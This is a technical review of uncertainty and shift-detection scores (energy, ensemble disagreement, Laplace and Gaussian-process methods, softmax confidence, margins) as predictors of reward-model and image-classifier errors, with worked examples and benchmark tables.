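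A better model of the training data can be a worse shift detector. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with familiar inputs that follow a bell curve around 0 and shifted inputs that follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and +2 the same score, although +2 is far more likely to be shifted, and its AUROC is about 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie, which gives the best possible AUROC of about 0.92.

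Density also depends on irrelevant distinctions. In another of their examples, the training data contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a typical dog breed is 100 times rarer than a typical cat breed, so a density model that distinguishes breeds will rate dogs as more anomalous than cats. Length causes a similar problem with text. An ordinary 200-token answer with an average log probability of −2 per token has a total of −400, while a bizarre 20-token answer with an average of −6 has a total of −120 and so appears more familiar. Averaging over tokens corrects this case, but highly repetitive text can then appear familiar because it is easy to predict.

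Another drawback of density as an error predictor is that it doesn't use the reward model. If a developer replaces the reward model with one that prefers the opposite response in every pair, each pair's density stays the same.

### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble is a set of K models that differ in their random seed, their data or their output layer. For one response, with scores r₁ to r_K and a mean score r̄, the usual measure of disagreement is the standard deviation

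u = √(Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1)).

It measures how much the score depends on arbitrary choices in training. But for preferences, this formula has the same defect as the energy score, because each model can have its own s_k(x). The table gives two invented pairs, each scored by three reward models.

| | Scores for A | Scores for B | Margins | Spread of A's scores | Spread of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
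| Pair 1 | 2.0, 5.0, −1.0 | 0.5, 3.5, −2.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Pair 2 | 0.5, −0.4, 0.2 | −0.5, 0.4, −0.2 | 1.0, −0.8, 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

On pair 1, the models agree completely about which response is better and by how much, but their scores are spread more than six times as widely as on pair 2, where one model prefers the other response. A monitor that used the spread of individual scores would wrongly flag pair 1 instead of pair 2.

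Combining the uncertainties of the two responses can overstate the uncertainty about which is better. *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval around its mean score and bounds the preference probability using the largest and smallest margins that the intervals allow. With intervals of one standard deviation, the margin for pair 1 could be anywhere from −4.5 to 7.5, so the probability that A is better could be anywhere from 1% to 99.9%, even though all three models give 82%. Each model's offset is the same for both responses, so it should cancel in the margin, but this calculation adds the offsets together.

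One remedy is to centre the rewards. *RewardUQ* does this with a penalty that pushes m towards zero, and calls the step crucial and often neglected. If centring worked perfectly on pair 1, every model would score the responses at 0.75 and −0.75, and the spread would vanish. The energy score would improve too, because with m at zero it depends only on the size of the margin. But the penalty applies only to training pairs, so the models' offsets may differ again on unfamiliar prompts.

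A developer who already has an ensemble can avoid the problem without retraining by measuring the spread of the margins. Each s_k(x) then cancels before the models are compared. The pairwise model that Xu and colleagues use also avoids the problem, because its output has no free constant. Enough data would therefore determine that output within the region the training data covers.

Even when disagreement is measured well, low disagreement doesn't show that an input is familiar, because models built on the same base may all interpret an unfamiliar input in the same way. It also doesn't show that the models are right, since they may all make the same mistake, as in the margarine example.

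### Laplace and Gaussian-process uncertainty

Training and running several models is expensive. Laplace methods instead estimate which other parameter values would have fitted the training data almost as well. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, a fixed language model turns each response into a list of features z, and a linear output layer computes the reward θᵀz. The uncertainty of that reward is

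u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the better and worse responses in each training pair, I is the identity matrix, and λ reflects how strongly the method assumes in advance that the weights θ are small. The matrix H grows in directions where training responses differed from each other, and u shrinks in those directions. (The full Laplace formula gives more weight to pairs with small margins, but *RewardUQ* leaves the weights out to save computation.)

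The free constant affects u too. Suppose the first of two features depends only on the prompt, so it's the same for both responses in a pair, and the second differs by 1 in each of 99 training pairs. With λ = 1, H has the values 1 and 100 on its diagonal. A response with features (3, 1) then has u = √(9 + 0.01), or about 3, and so does a competing response with features (3, 0). Applying the formula to the difference between them, (0, 1), gives only 0.1. The margin, which is the quantity that matters, is therefore quite certain even though each score is very uncertain.

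Xu and colleagues use a related method called a spectral-normalized Gaussian process, which needs only one model and one pass per pair. Spectral normalization limits how much certain layers can stretch their inputs, which helps distances between features to reflect differences between inputs. A final layer converts the pair's features h into a list of random cosine functions, φ(h), and computes a raw margin g(h) from them. The reported margin and the uncertainty are

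d = g(h) / u, with u = √(1 + λ φ(h)ᵀ Σ φ(h)).

In this formula λ is a scaling factor, and Σ is a covariance matrix that shrinks in directions with plenty of training data. The uncertainty u is therefore never less than 1 and grows as a pair becomes less like the training pairs. If g is 3 and u is 1.5, the margin falls to 2 and the confidence falls from 95% to 88%. Dividing by u can lower the confidence in a wrong preference but can't reverse the preference.

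Xu and colleagues interpret g as the aleatoric part and u as the epistemic part. This is reasonable as long as we treat g as the model's estimate of how much people would agree. If the model has learned a misleading rule, g can be large on a pair that divides people evenly.

These methods use learned features, so they can miss shift in the same way as the Mahalanobis distance. If dogs and cats have the same features, they also get the same uncertainty. The methods can also miss errors caused by reversed training labels. In the linear Laplace version, reversing every label swaps z⁺ and z⁻, which changes only the sign of their difference and leaves H unchanged. A reward model trained entirely on reversed labels would therefore have the same u as one trained on correct labels.

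### The argument that supervised models answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that the failures of these scores as shift detectors have a common cause. A shift detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, but features only show whether the network represents the input unusually, and logits only show whether the network is uncertain which familiar label to assign. Training a network only on familiar classes does not push it to learn what separates those classes from everything else, so Li and colleagues conclude that adjusting the scores can't solve the problem.

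Their main evidence comes from an "oracle", a linear classifier they trained on the network's features using both familiar and shifted images. Ordinary detectors have no shifted images to train on, so the oracle indicates how well a detector could do at best with these features. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder shifted images from familiar ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the images better using the same features.

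The oracle also showed that useful information may be present but hard to find. When the researchers kept only the feature directions that worked best for a given shifted dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But those directions did worse on other datasets, so a developer who doesn't know what shift to expect can't choose them in advance.

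Tests of scores based on logits show that models make confident predictions on many shifted inputs. Across 14 image models and three shifted datasets, a maximum-probability threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of shifted ones. Thresholds on the energy score and two similar measures also accepted more than 60%. In a test with text, using a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, thresholds on all four scores accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset of image captions.

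They then considered the usual remedies:

- **Hybrid scores** add a feature distance to a logit score. This helped with images of textures but gave no consistent advantage elsewhere, and neither component helps when the features overlap.
- **Outlier exposure** trains the classifier to be uncertain on a chosen set of unusual images. It improved the detection of most new classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.
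- **An extra "other" class** works only if the training examples resemble the shifted inputs that arrive later. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines that learned cups and skyscrapers as "other" could recognize bottles and cans as "other", but it failed on hamsters and mice.
- **Ensembles and Laplace methods** estimate epistemic uncertainty, which falls as familiar data accumulates. With enough data it would vanish, although new classes would still exist. In an experiment with a Laplace method, shift detection became worse as the training set grew.
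- **Larger models** do better, but slowly. On a set of new classes, maximum probability let through 83.2% of shifted images with a small network and 56.2% with a very large one. Even for the large network, the oracle's error exceeded 5%.

The argument about ensembles is the weakest of these. It depends on the assumption that enough data determines the model, which is plausible for the single linear layer in the experiment. A large network may have many solutions that agree on all familiar inputs and differ elsewhere. For example, one reward model might learn "correct is better" while another learns "boxed is better". Such models could still disagree after training on any amount of familiar data.

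### Replies from defenders

Most defenders of the energy score rely on empirical results. LeVine and colleagues chose it because it had beaten maximum probability on nearly all benchmarks and needs only the reward model's outputs, which may be all that a user of a commercial system can see. In their own tests, it also detected randomly altered words better. These are fair reasons to use the score as a rough detector of shift, but the objection that m is undetermined still stands, and classifier benchmarks are weak evidence of how m will behave in another reward model.

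*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* describes shift detection as working reasonably well in practice and existing theory as too pessimistic. Much of that theory requires uniform learnability, meaning that one amount of training data must suffice in every case. If the amount can depend on the case, several impossibility results become positive results. But these results concern algorithms designed for detection, so they don't show that a network trained to classify or to predict preferences will have features suitable for detection.

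Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than chance. The training data included memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, so scoring them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the models, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

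But the corrected tests partly support Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the shift detected it with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. Balachandran calls the two findings complementary.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) suggests that detectors differ too much to be judged as a group. It tested 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers that had the same architecture but were trained with different methods. Many detectors worked well on classifiers with standard training but deteriorated with other training methods. Detectors that used richer internal information deteriorated less. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector that worked for one reward model will work for another with the same architecture.

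### A poor shift detector can be a good error predictor

Li and colleagues judge these scores by whether they detect distribution shift. Several of the failures they report would be harmless, or even useful, in a monitor for reward model errors.

For example, many familiar photographs in their tests contained several objects, so more than one label could be correct. Classifiers were less certain about these images, and uncertainty scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A shift detector should not flag these familiar photographs, but an error predictor probably should, since the classifier's answer is more likely to differ from the single reference label. The image captions, by contrast, call for the same judgement as the training sentences, so the language model may well be right about most of the pairs that the shift detectors failed to flag.

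The same applies to epistemic uncertainty that falls as data accumulates. If the labels are sound, more data should make the reward model more accurate on rare kinds of pairs, so the warning score should fall. A shift detector should still flag these pairs because they are as rare as before.

Research on classifiers gives some support for separating the two tasks. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) concludes that how well a score detects shift does not reliably predict how well it finds misclassified images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats the two abilities as complementary and combines methods for both in one classifier.

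Confident errors are a problem both for detecting shift and for predicting errors. When a network confidently classifies a dog as a truck, maximum probability misses both the shift and the error. Missing features, however, affect a reward model differently from a classifier, because a reward model compares two responses. Suppose its features can't distinguish a valid German contract clause from one that relies on a repealed statute. If the two clauses are otherwise alike, they will get nearly the same score, and the monitor will rightly flag the pair because the margin is small. If the invalid clause is also longer and more polished, the reward model may score it much higher, and the monitor will miss the error.

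## How well detector scores find the errors of image classifiers

A poor shift detector may still find errors, and researchers have studied this possibility most thoroughly with image classifiers. Every test image has a known class, so researchers can check whether the classifier got it wrong. They can also create shift easily, by blurring the images or adding images from another collection. They then know whether each image is shifted and whether the classifier got it wrong, so they can measure how well the same detector score predicts each.

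### Perfect shift detection still misses errors

Guérin and colleagues used three collections of small images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain animals and everyday objects in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine shifted datasets. Three contained only new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the collection's images, and three contained adversarial images, which have tiny changes computed to make a classifier fail. They used two networks for each of the 27 shifted datasets, which gave 54 test cases.

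The researchers knew which images were shifted, so they could simulate a perfect shift detector and count the classifier errors it caught. Images from new classes are the most favourable case, because the classifier gets all of them wrong. Even in this case, the detector's median recall (the share of all errors it caught) was below 0.93. Recall was lower for altered and adversarial images, and there the detector also flagged many images that the classifier had got right.

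With new classes, all the missed errors are on familiar images. If a test has equal numbers of familiar and new-class images, recall is 1/(1 + e), where e is the classifier's error rate on familiar images. That gives 95% for a classifier with a 5% error rate and 80% for one with a 25% error rate. Adding new-class images would raise the recall without improving the detector.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Four were maximum softmax probability (the probability of the classifier's top class), the energy score, and a version of each that first clips unusually large activations (ReAct). The other two were the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and flags anything outside them. The monitors ranked differently for finding errors than for finding shifted images. Outside-the-Box had the highest recall for errors but not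 for shifted images, and clipping helped most clearly with errors. A developer who used a shift benchmark to choose a monitor could easily have picked the wrong one for finding errors.

Whether a monitor targets errors or distribution shift also affects how it should be built. Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box only to the training images that the classifier had labeled correctly. Its average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision, the share of flagged images that were errors, stayed at about 0.68. There is no reason to leave out the misclassified training images when fitting a shift detector, since they come from the same distribution as the others.

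### The risk-coverage curve

A method can raise a monitor's AUROC for detecting errors while making the classifier worse, so Jaeger and colleagues recommend comparing monitors by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and risk is the classifier's error rate on those inputs. AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

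Suppose a classifier labels five images, and the monitor accepts them in order of confidence.

| Images accepted | Confidence of the latest | Classifier right about it? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | yes | 0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | no | 33% |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes | 25% |
| 5 | 0.60 | no | 40% |

The average risk is 19.7%. (Jaeger and colleagues join the points with straight lines, which gives a slightly different figure.) If both errors had come last, the average would have been 13%, the lowest possible for a classifier with two errors in five. The difference of 6.7 points, called the excess AURC, measures only the quality of the ordering.

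Now suppose a new training method leaves the confidences unchanged but makes the classifier wrong about the fourth image too. The three errors then have the three lowest confidences, so the AUROC for errors rises from 0.83 to a perfect 1. AURC gets worse, rising to 28.7%, because the risk is now 50% when the monitor accepts four images and 60% when it accepts all five.

AURC is very sensitive to confident errors, because if the top-ranked image is an error, the risk is 100% when the monitor accepts only that image. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also report AUGRC, a 2024 variant that divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all images, whether accepted or not. AUGRC is 16% in the original five-image example.

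### Softmax confidence across many kinds of shift

Jaeger and colleagues compared about a dozen scores on six image collections, which included wildlife photographs and medical tissue images. The tests covered unseen varieties of known classes, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and new classes. The scores came from several research fields that had rarely compared methods with each other.

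No published method beat softmax confidence across the whole range. Its best version was sometimes the plain maximum probability and sometimes an average over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). The table compares the maximum probability with the Mahalanobis distance, a leading shift detector at the time, on a vision transformer.

| Familiar data | Test images | AURC, softmax | AURC, Mahalanobis |
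|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| SVHN | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Wildlife photographs | Unseen animals | 26.7% | 36.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance did worse on familiar images and under covariate shift, and more than doubled the AURC on unseen varieties. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that shift detectors perform best only on new classes that differ strongly from the familiar ones. Their figures are slightly more mixed, because the Mahalanobis distance also did better on the new classes from CIFAR-10, which they count as similar to those in CIFAR-100. It did much worse on the unseen animals.

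The choice of measure can change which method scores better. ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict the classifier's errors. Its original publication reported that it had a higher AUROC for errors than softmax confidence averaged over predictions made with dropout, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, which improves AURC, a measure where lower is better. On familiar CIFAR-100 images, the averaged softmax confidence had an AURC of 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

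They also tested whether it helps to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric score generally did better on familiar images, as theory predicts, but the epistemic score had no such advantage on shifted images. Rounding may also have made softmax confidence look worse than it is in earlier comparisons. On CIFAR-10, rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic reduced its AUROC for detecting the vision transformer's errors from 0.949 to 0.859.

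### Why better shift detection can hurt error prediction

Zhu and colleagues tested how well popular shift-detection methods find a classifier's errors on familiar images. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors made by one of their networks, a 110-layer ResNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Maximum logit | 0.85 | 0.78 |
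| Energy | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ReAct | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| ODIN | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| LogitNorm training | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Outlier exposure training | 0.90 | 0.84 |

ODIN changes the image slightly and rescales the logits before computing the confidence. LogitNorm and outlier exposure change how the network is trained, while the other methods only compute a different score. All of them were worse than softmax confidence at finding the classifier's errors, although outlier exposure was almost as good on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues found the same on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

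Their explanation is partly that the two tasks have different optimal rules, one based on class probability and the other on density, and partly that training a network to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones does not require it to separate its correct answers from its mistakes. Such training can also bring the network's confidences for all familiar images closer together.

For instance, suppose a network's average confidence is 0.95 on familiar images it classifies correctly, 0.70 on familiar images it misclassifies, and 0.80 on unfamiliar images. After training on outliers, the three averages might be 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30. Unfamiliar images are now easy to identify by their low confidence, but the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers on familiar images has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.05. Although these numbers are invented, Zhu and colleagues found that the confidences of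 right and wrong answers overlapped more with shift-detection methods than with the baseline.

Calibrating a classifier can also make its errors harder to detect. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, reduced the AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 from 0.90 to 0.81. It lowers confidence on correct answers as well as wrong ones, and so discards information about which images were hard.

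The two goals need not conflict. Zhu and colleagues looked for "flat minima", settings of the network's weights where small changes barely affect the loss. To find them, they averaged the weights from several points in training and trained the network to withstand the worst small change to its weights. This raised the AUROC for errors to 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, and they report that it also improved shift detection and calibration. They also noticed that accuracy kept rising late in ordinary training while the AUROC for errors fell, so choosing the most accurate version of a model may make its errors harder to find.

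### Assessing misclassifications and new classes together

A deployed classifier misclassifies some images from familiar classes and also receives images from new classes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, published in 2026, proposes scoring familiarity and confidence separately, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an answer only if the image passes both thresholds. To evaluate such a system, the researchers extended AURC by redefining coverage as the share of familiar images accepted and using the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage. Accepting an image from a new class always counts as an error.

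The table shows the effect of adding a nearest-neighbour distance to softmax confidence. DeiT-B is a vision transformer.

| Familiar data and network | New classes | AURC, softmax alone | AURC, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Similar to familiar ones | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Very different | 36.8% | 33.5% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | Similar to familiar ones | 24.1% | 22.9% |
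| ImageNet, DeiT-B | Very different | 9.8% | 7.9% |

The second score helped more when the new classes were very different. Some improvement is built into the measure, though, because the familiarity threshold can be set so loosely that it rejects nothing. Two scores can therefore never do worse than softmax alone.

Another experiment avoided this advantage by fixing the thresholds in advance, using CIFAR-10 as the source of new classes, and then testing the system on handwritten digits. The researchers measured F1, which combines precision and recall, for accepting correct answers on familiar images. Softmax confidence alone scored 24.4%, a ReAct familiarity score alone 24.9%, and the two together 26.0%. With the best thresholds for the digits, the two scores together would have reached 31.9%. Choosing the thresholds on the wrong kind of shift therefore lowered F1 by 5.9 points, much more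 than the 1.6 points gained by adding the familiarity score to softmax confidence.

In some cases, better training helped at least as much as adding a second score. The SURE+ training recipe, which combines varied image alterations with a search for flat minima, raised the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. Using softmax confidence alone, the retrained network had an AURC of 17.3% on similar new classes and 31.4% on very different ones. Both were lower than the original network's AURCs using softmax confidence and nearest-neighbour distance together.

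### Larger networks and newer scores

Many newer networks and scores have appeared since Guérin, Jaeger and their colleagues published their studies in 2022, but softmax confidence has remained hard to beat at finding errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on a convolutional network and a vision transformer. For both networks, simple probability scores were still best at finding errors on familiar images, but the best shift detector depended on the network and on how different the new classes were. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise reports that elaborate alternatives have rarely outperformed simple scores in careful tests of failure detection.

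The largest recent comparison concerns covariate shift, where a classifier can still be right. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested softmax confidence against 19 other scores on five ImageNet networks. They used corrupted photographs, artistic renditions of familiar classes, and natural photographs that are hard to classify, which gave 385 combinations of network and shift. On one vision transformer, softmax confidence had an average AUROC for errors of 0.854. The nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.494 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.423, both slightly worse than chance. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.807, still below softmax confidence at 0.853.

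Shin and Kim argue that most feature distances add little to softmax confidence because they largely measure how well the classes are separated, which the confidence already reflects. Their score, CANARY, removes the directions in which the training features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures an image's distance to the training images of the predicted class that the classifier got right, and it combines this distance with softmax confidence. By excess AURC, the combination matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 cases and fell only slightly short in the other three.

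Average AUROC also rose only slightly, from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on the vision transformer and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on EfficientNet, where softmax confidence was weakest. Softmax confidence kept 70% to 95% of the weight in the combination. CANARY can't detect a confident error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class.

### From images to preference pairs

The reasons for grading a monitor on actual errors apply equally to reward models, but particular scores may rank differently on reward models than on image classifiers.

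Shift detectors did best in tests with new classes, where the classifier is always wrong. Preference pairs have no new classes, and even a reward model that scores at random is right half the time. The tests on altered images and unseen varieties are closer to the reward model case, and in those tests softmax confidence usually predicted errors better than shift detectors did.

When there are only two options, maximum probability, entropy and the gap between the two probabilities all rank pairs in the same order, by the absolute margin. Energy and the maximum logit remain different, but they depend partly on the mean reward, which preference training does not determine. CANARY's distance to the predicted class has no obvious equivalent for reward models, because "the first response is better" doesn't describe a recognisable kind of input.

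Preference labels are also noisier than image labels, which limits how well any monitor can detect errors. In the earlier example, annotators split 60 to 40 on 30% of pairs and 95 to 5 on the rest, and the reward model always picks the response the majority prefers. If a single annotator supplies each reference label, even a monitor given the exact split on every pair would have an AUROC for errors of only about 0.78. That score would look mediocre for an image-classifier monitor, but no monitor could beat it here without information about which annotator would supply the label.

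Reward models also make errors on familiar inputs much more often than image classifiers do. Zhu and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers were wrong on 4% to 6% of familiar images, while reward models are often wrong on 20% or more of familiar pairs. At the error rates LeVine and colleagues measured, 44% of the errors in an even mix of English and fully translated pairs would be on the English pairs, so a perfect detector of translation would miss them.

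## How well detector scores find the errors of reward models

Researchers have tested far fewer monitors on reward models than on image classifiers. The results are also harder to compare, because some studies count reward model errors while others measure how far a predicted probability or rating is from a reference value. That distance can be large even when the reward model prefers the right response.

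### Ensemble disagreement and an oracle

One of the first direct tests gave a discouraging result. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned copies of one small language model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each copy started with a different random output layer and was trained on a different random half of the comparisons.

A single human label isn't enough to show how likely people in general are to prefer a summary, so Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They used this "oracle" to generate new labels for some of the pairs and trained the ensemble on them. The detector score for a pair was the variance of the ensemble members' probabilities. They measured error with KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions,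 in this case the model's and the oracle's.

The Spearman rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and reached 0.36 with 42. This correlation is 1 when the pairs rank in the same order on both quantities and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variance in error. Some of the weakness with three members is noise, because three numbers give a poor estimate of a variance, but an ensemble fourteen times as large did only moderately better.

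The KL divergence measures how far the ensemble's probabilities are from the oracle's, not whether the ensemble prefers the wrong summary. If the oracle gives a summary a 95% chance of being preferred and the ensemble gives it 60%, the divergence is large, but the ensemble still picks the better summary. If the oracle gives it 49% and the ensemble 51%, the ensemble picks the worse one, yet the divergence is hundreds of times smaller. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement only weakly predicts inaccurate probabilities, and it gives only indirect evidence about whether disagreement predicts wrong preferences.

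Gleave and Irving also tried active learning, in which a method chooses the pairs for people to label. The method repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and picked one, until it had 4,096 labels. Picking the pair with the most disagreement or the least confident prediction didn't make the final reward model significantly more accurate than picking at random. A good error predictor could fail this test too, because a label improves the model little if annotators are divided about the pair. But the weak correlation with the oracle suggests that the disagreement score itself was much of the problem.

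The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members predicted its errors poorly. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' later comparison of pretraining runs supports this. The 2022 models were also very small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and agreed with human labels on only 61% to 65% of held-out Reddit pairs.

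### Distance from the training data

Xu and colleagues tested their Gaussian-process uncertainty, u, which is higher for response pairs that are less like the training pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2, labelled with human preferences. They ran each test pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any bias towards whichever response the model reads first.

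The uncertainty layer reduced accuracy only slightly. On 352 validation pairs from HelpSteer2, the model matched the labels 79.3% of the time, compared with 80.1% for an ordinary version. Its accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on the 11,943 comparisons in RM-Bench.

Xu and colleagues divided the pairs in each benchmark into ten equal groups by uncertainty. Accuracy tended to fall as uncertainty rose, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench. Chance is an implausible explanation for this trend, but the p-values are a poor measure of its strength, because even a weak trend can produce tiny p-values when there are thousands of pairs.

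The p-values and sample sizes imply a rank correlation between uncertainty and error of only about 0.2 on both benchmarks. If ρ is that correlation and e is the error rate, then

AUROC for errors = 1/2 + ρ / √(12e(1 − e)).

This gives an AUROC of about 0.68 on RewardBench and 0.64 on RM-Bench. Xu and colleagues don't report these figures, and both figures assume that the p-values refer to individual pairs. A developer who has to decide about one pair gets a much weaker signal than a plot of ten groups suggests, because each point in the plot averages hundreds or thousands of pairs.

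### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

In the same work, Xu and colleagues ran a practical test that used uncertainty to route pairs. The reward model decided the pairs with low uncertainty, and DeepSeek-R1 decided the rest. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

Sending every pair to the judge raised accuracy by 5.0 points on RewardBench (from 87.3% to 92.3%) and by 20.1 points on RM-Bench (from 68.0% to 88.1%). The last two columns, calculated from the published accuracies, give the share of that gain achieved at each budget.

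| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Share of gain, uncertain | Share of gain, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 14% | −2% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 38% | 4% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 66% | 18% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 86% | 36% |
| RM-Bench | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 3% | 2% |
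| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 18% | 10% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 43% | 27% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 69% | 45% |

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty beat choosing them at random at every budget, but by very little at the top of the RM-Bench ranking. Sending the judge the 242 most uncertain comparisons raised accuracy by 0.7 points, only 0.2 more than sending it random ones. Accuracy would have risen by about 2 points if the reward model had been wrong on all 242 and the judge had corrected every one. A company that can check only the most uncertain 2% of its pairs would get little from this score on data like RM-Bench.

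These shares depend on the judge as well as the detector score. A correct flag doesn't improve accuracy if the judge makes the same mistake as the reward model, and flagging can lower accuracy on pairs where the judge is worse. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, the reward model alone was right 95.8% of the time and the judge alone 95.5%. Sending the more uncertain pairs to the judge at the largest budget raised accuracy to 98.3%, so the two must have made different mistakes. On safety pairs, however, uncertainty routing reached only 90.0% at that budget, while random routing reached 91.6%.

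Part of the advantage over random routing may come from detecting which subject a pair belongs to. On RM-Bench, the judge could add 36 points in mathematics and 34 in code, but less than 1 in safety. A score that sent mostly mathematics and code to the judge would therefore do well even if it couldn't identify the reward model's errors within either subject. If the benchmark's four domains were equally large and the whole 44.1% budget went to randomly chosen mathematics and code pairs, accuracy would be about 83%, slightly more than uncertainty routing achieved. The benchmark-wide result is therefore compatible with a score that mainly detects subjects far from the training data. Such a score would still be useful to a developer with this reward model and this judge, but the benefit might not carry over to other reward models and judges.

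Some evidence suggests that the score also tracks difficulty. The judge took longer per pair on uncertain pairs than on random ones. On RewardBench, judging 719 uncertain pairs took about 540 seconds, as did judging 1,270 random ones, and the uncertain pairs still led to higher accuracy (90.6% vs. 89.1%).

Xu and colleagues left aleatoric uncertainty out of their routing score, so they did not try routing the pairs with the smallest margins. But the margin is the closest equivalent to softmax confidence, which was hard to beat at finding the errors of image classifiers. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether u finds errors that the margin would miss.

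### The margin as a detector score

*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin as the detector score. Its reward model is a 14-billion-parameter language model that reads two responses and answers "A" or "B". The model's confidence is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, which is the absolute margin for a model with two options. If its confidence is below a threshold, the model writes out its reasoning and answers again.

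Before building the system, they plotted confidence against accuracy for six other language models on three training datasets and two benchmarks. Accuracy generally rose with confidence in every combination. For the finished model, they also report error rates above and below a threshold of 5. The reference labels come from RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, whose difficult pairs are labeled for objective correctness. The last two columns are calculated from the others, with "below the threshold" counted as a flag.

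| Benchmark | Pairs above threshold | Error rate above | Error rate below | Share of errors flagged | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% | 75% | 0.73 |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% | 68% | 0.67 |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% | 79% | 0.60 |

A single threshold discards the order of the pairs on each side of it, so the full margin would probably have a somewhat higher AUROC. The share of errors flagged can also mislead. On JudgeBench, the flag covers 79% of the errors but also 59% of the pairs the model got right.

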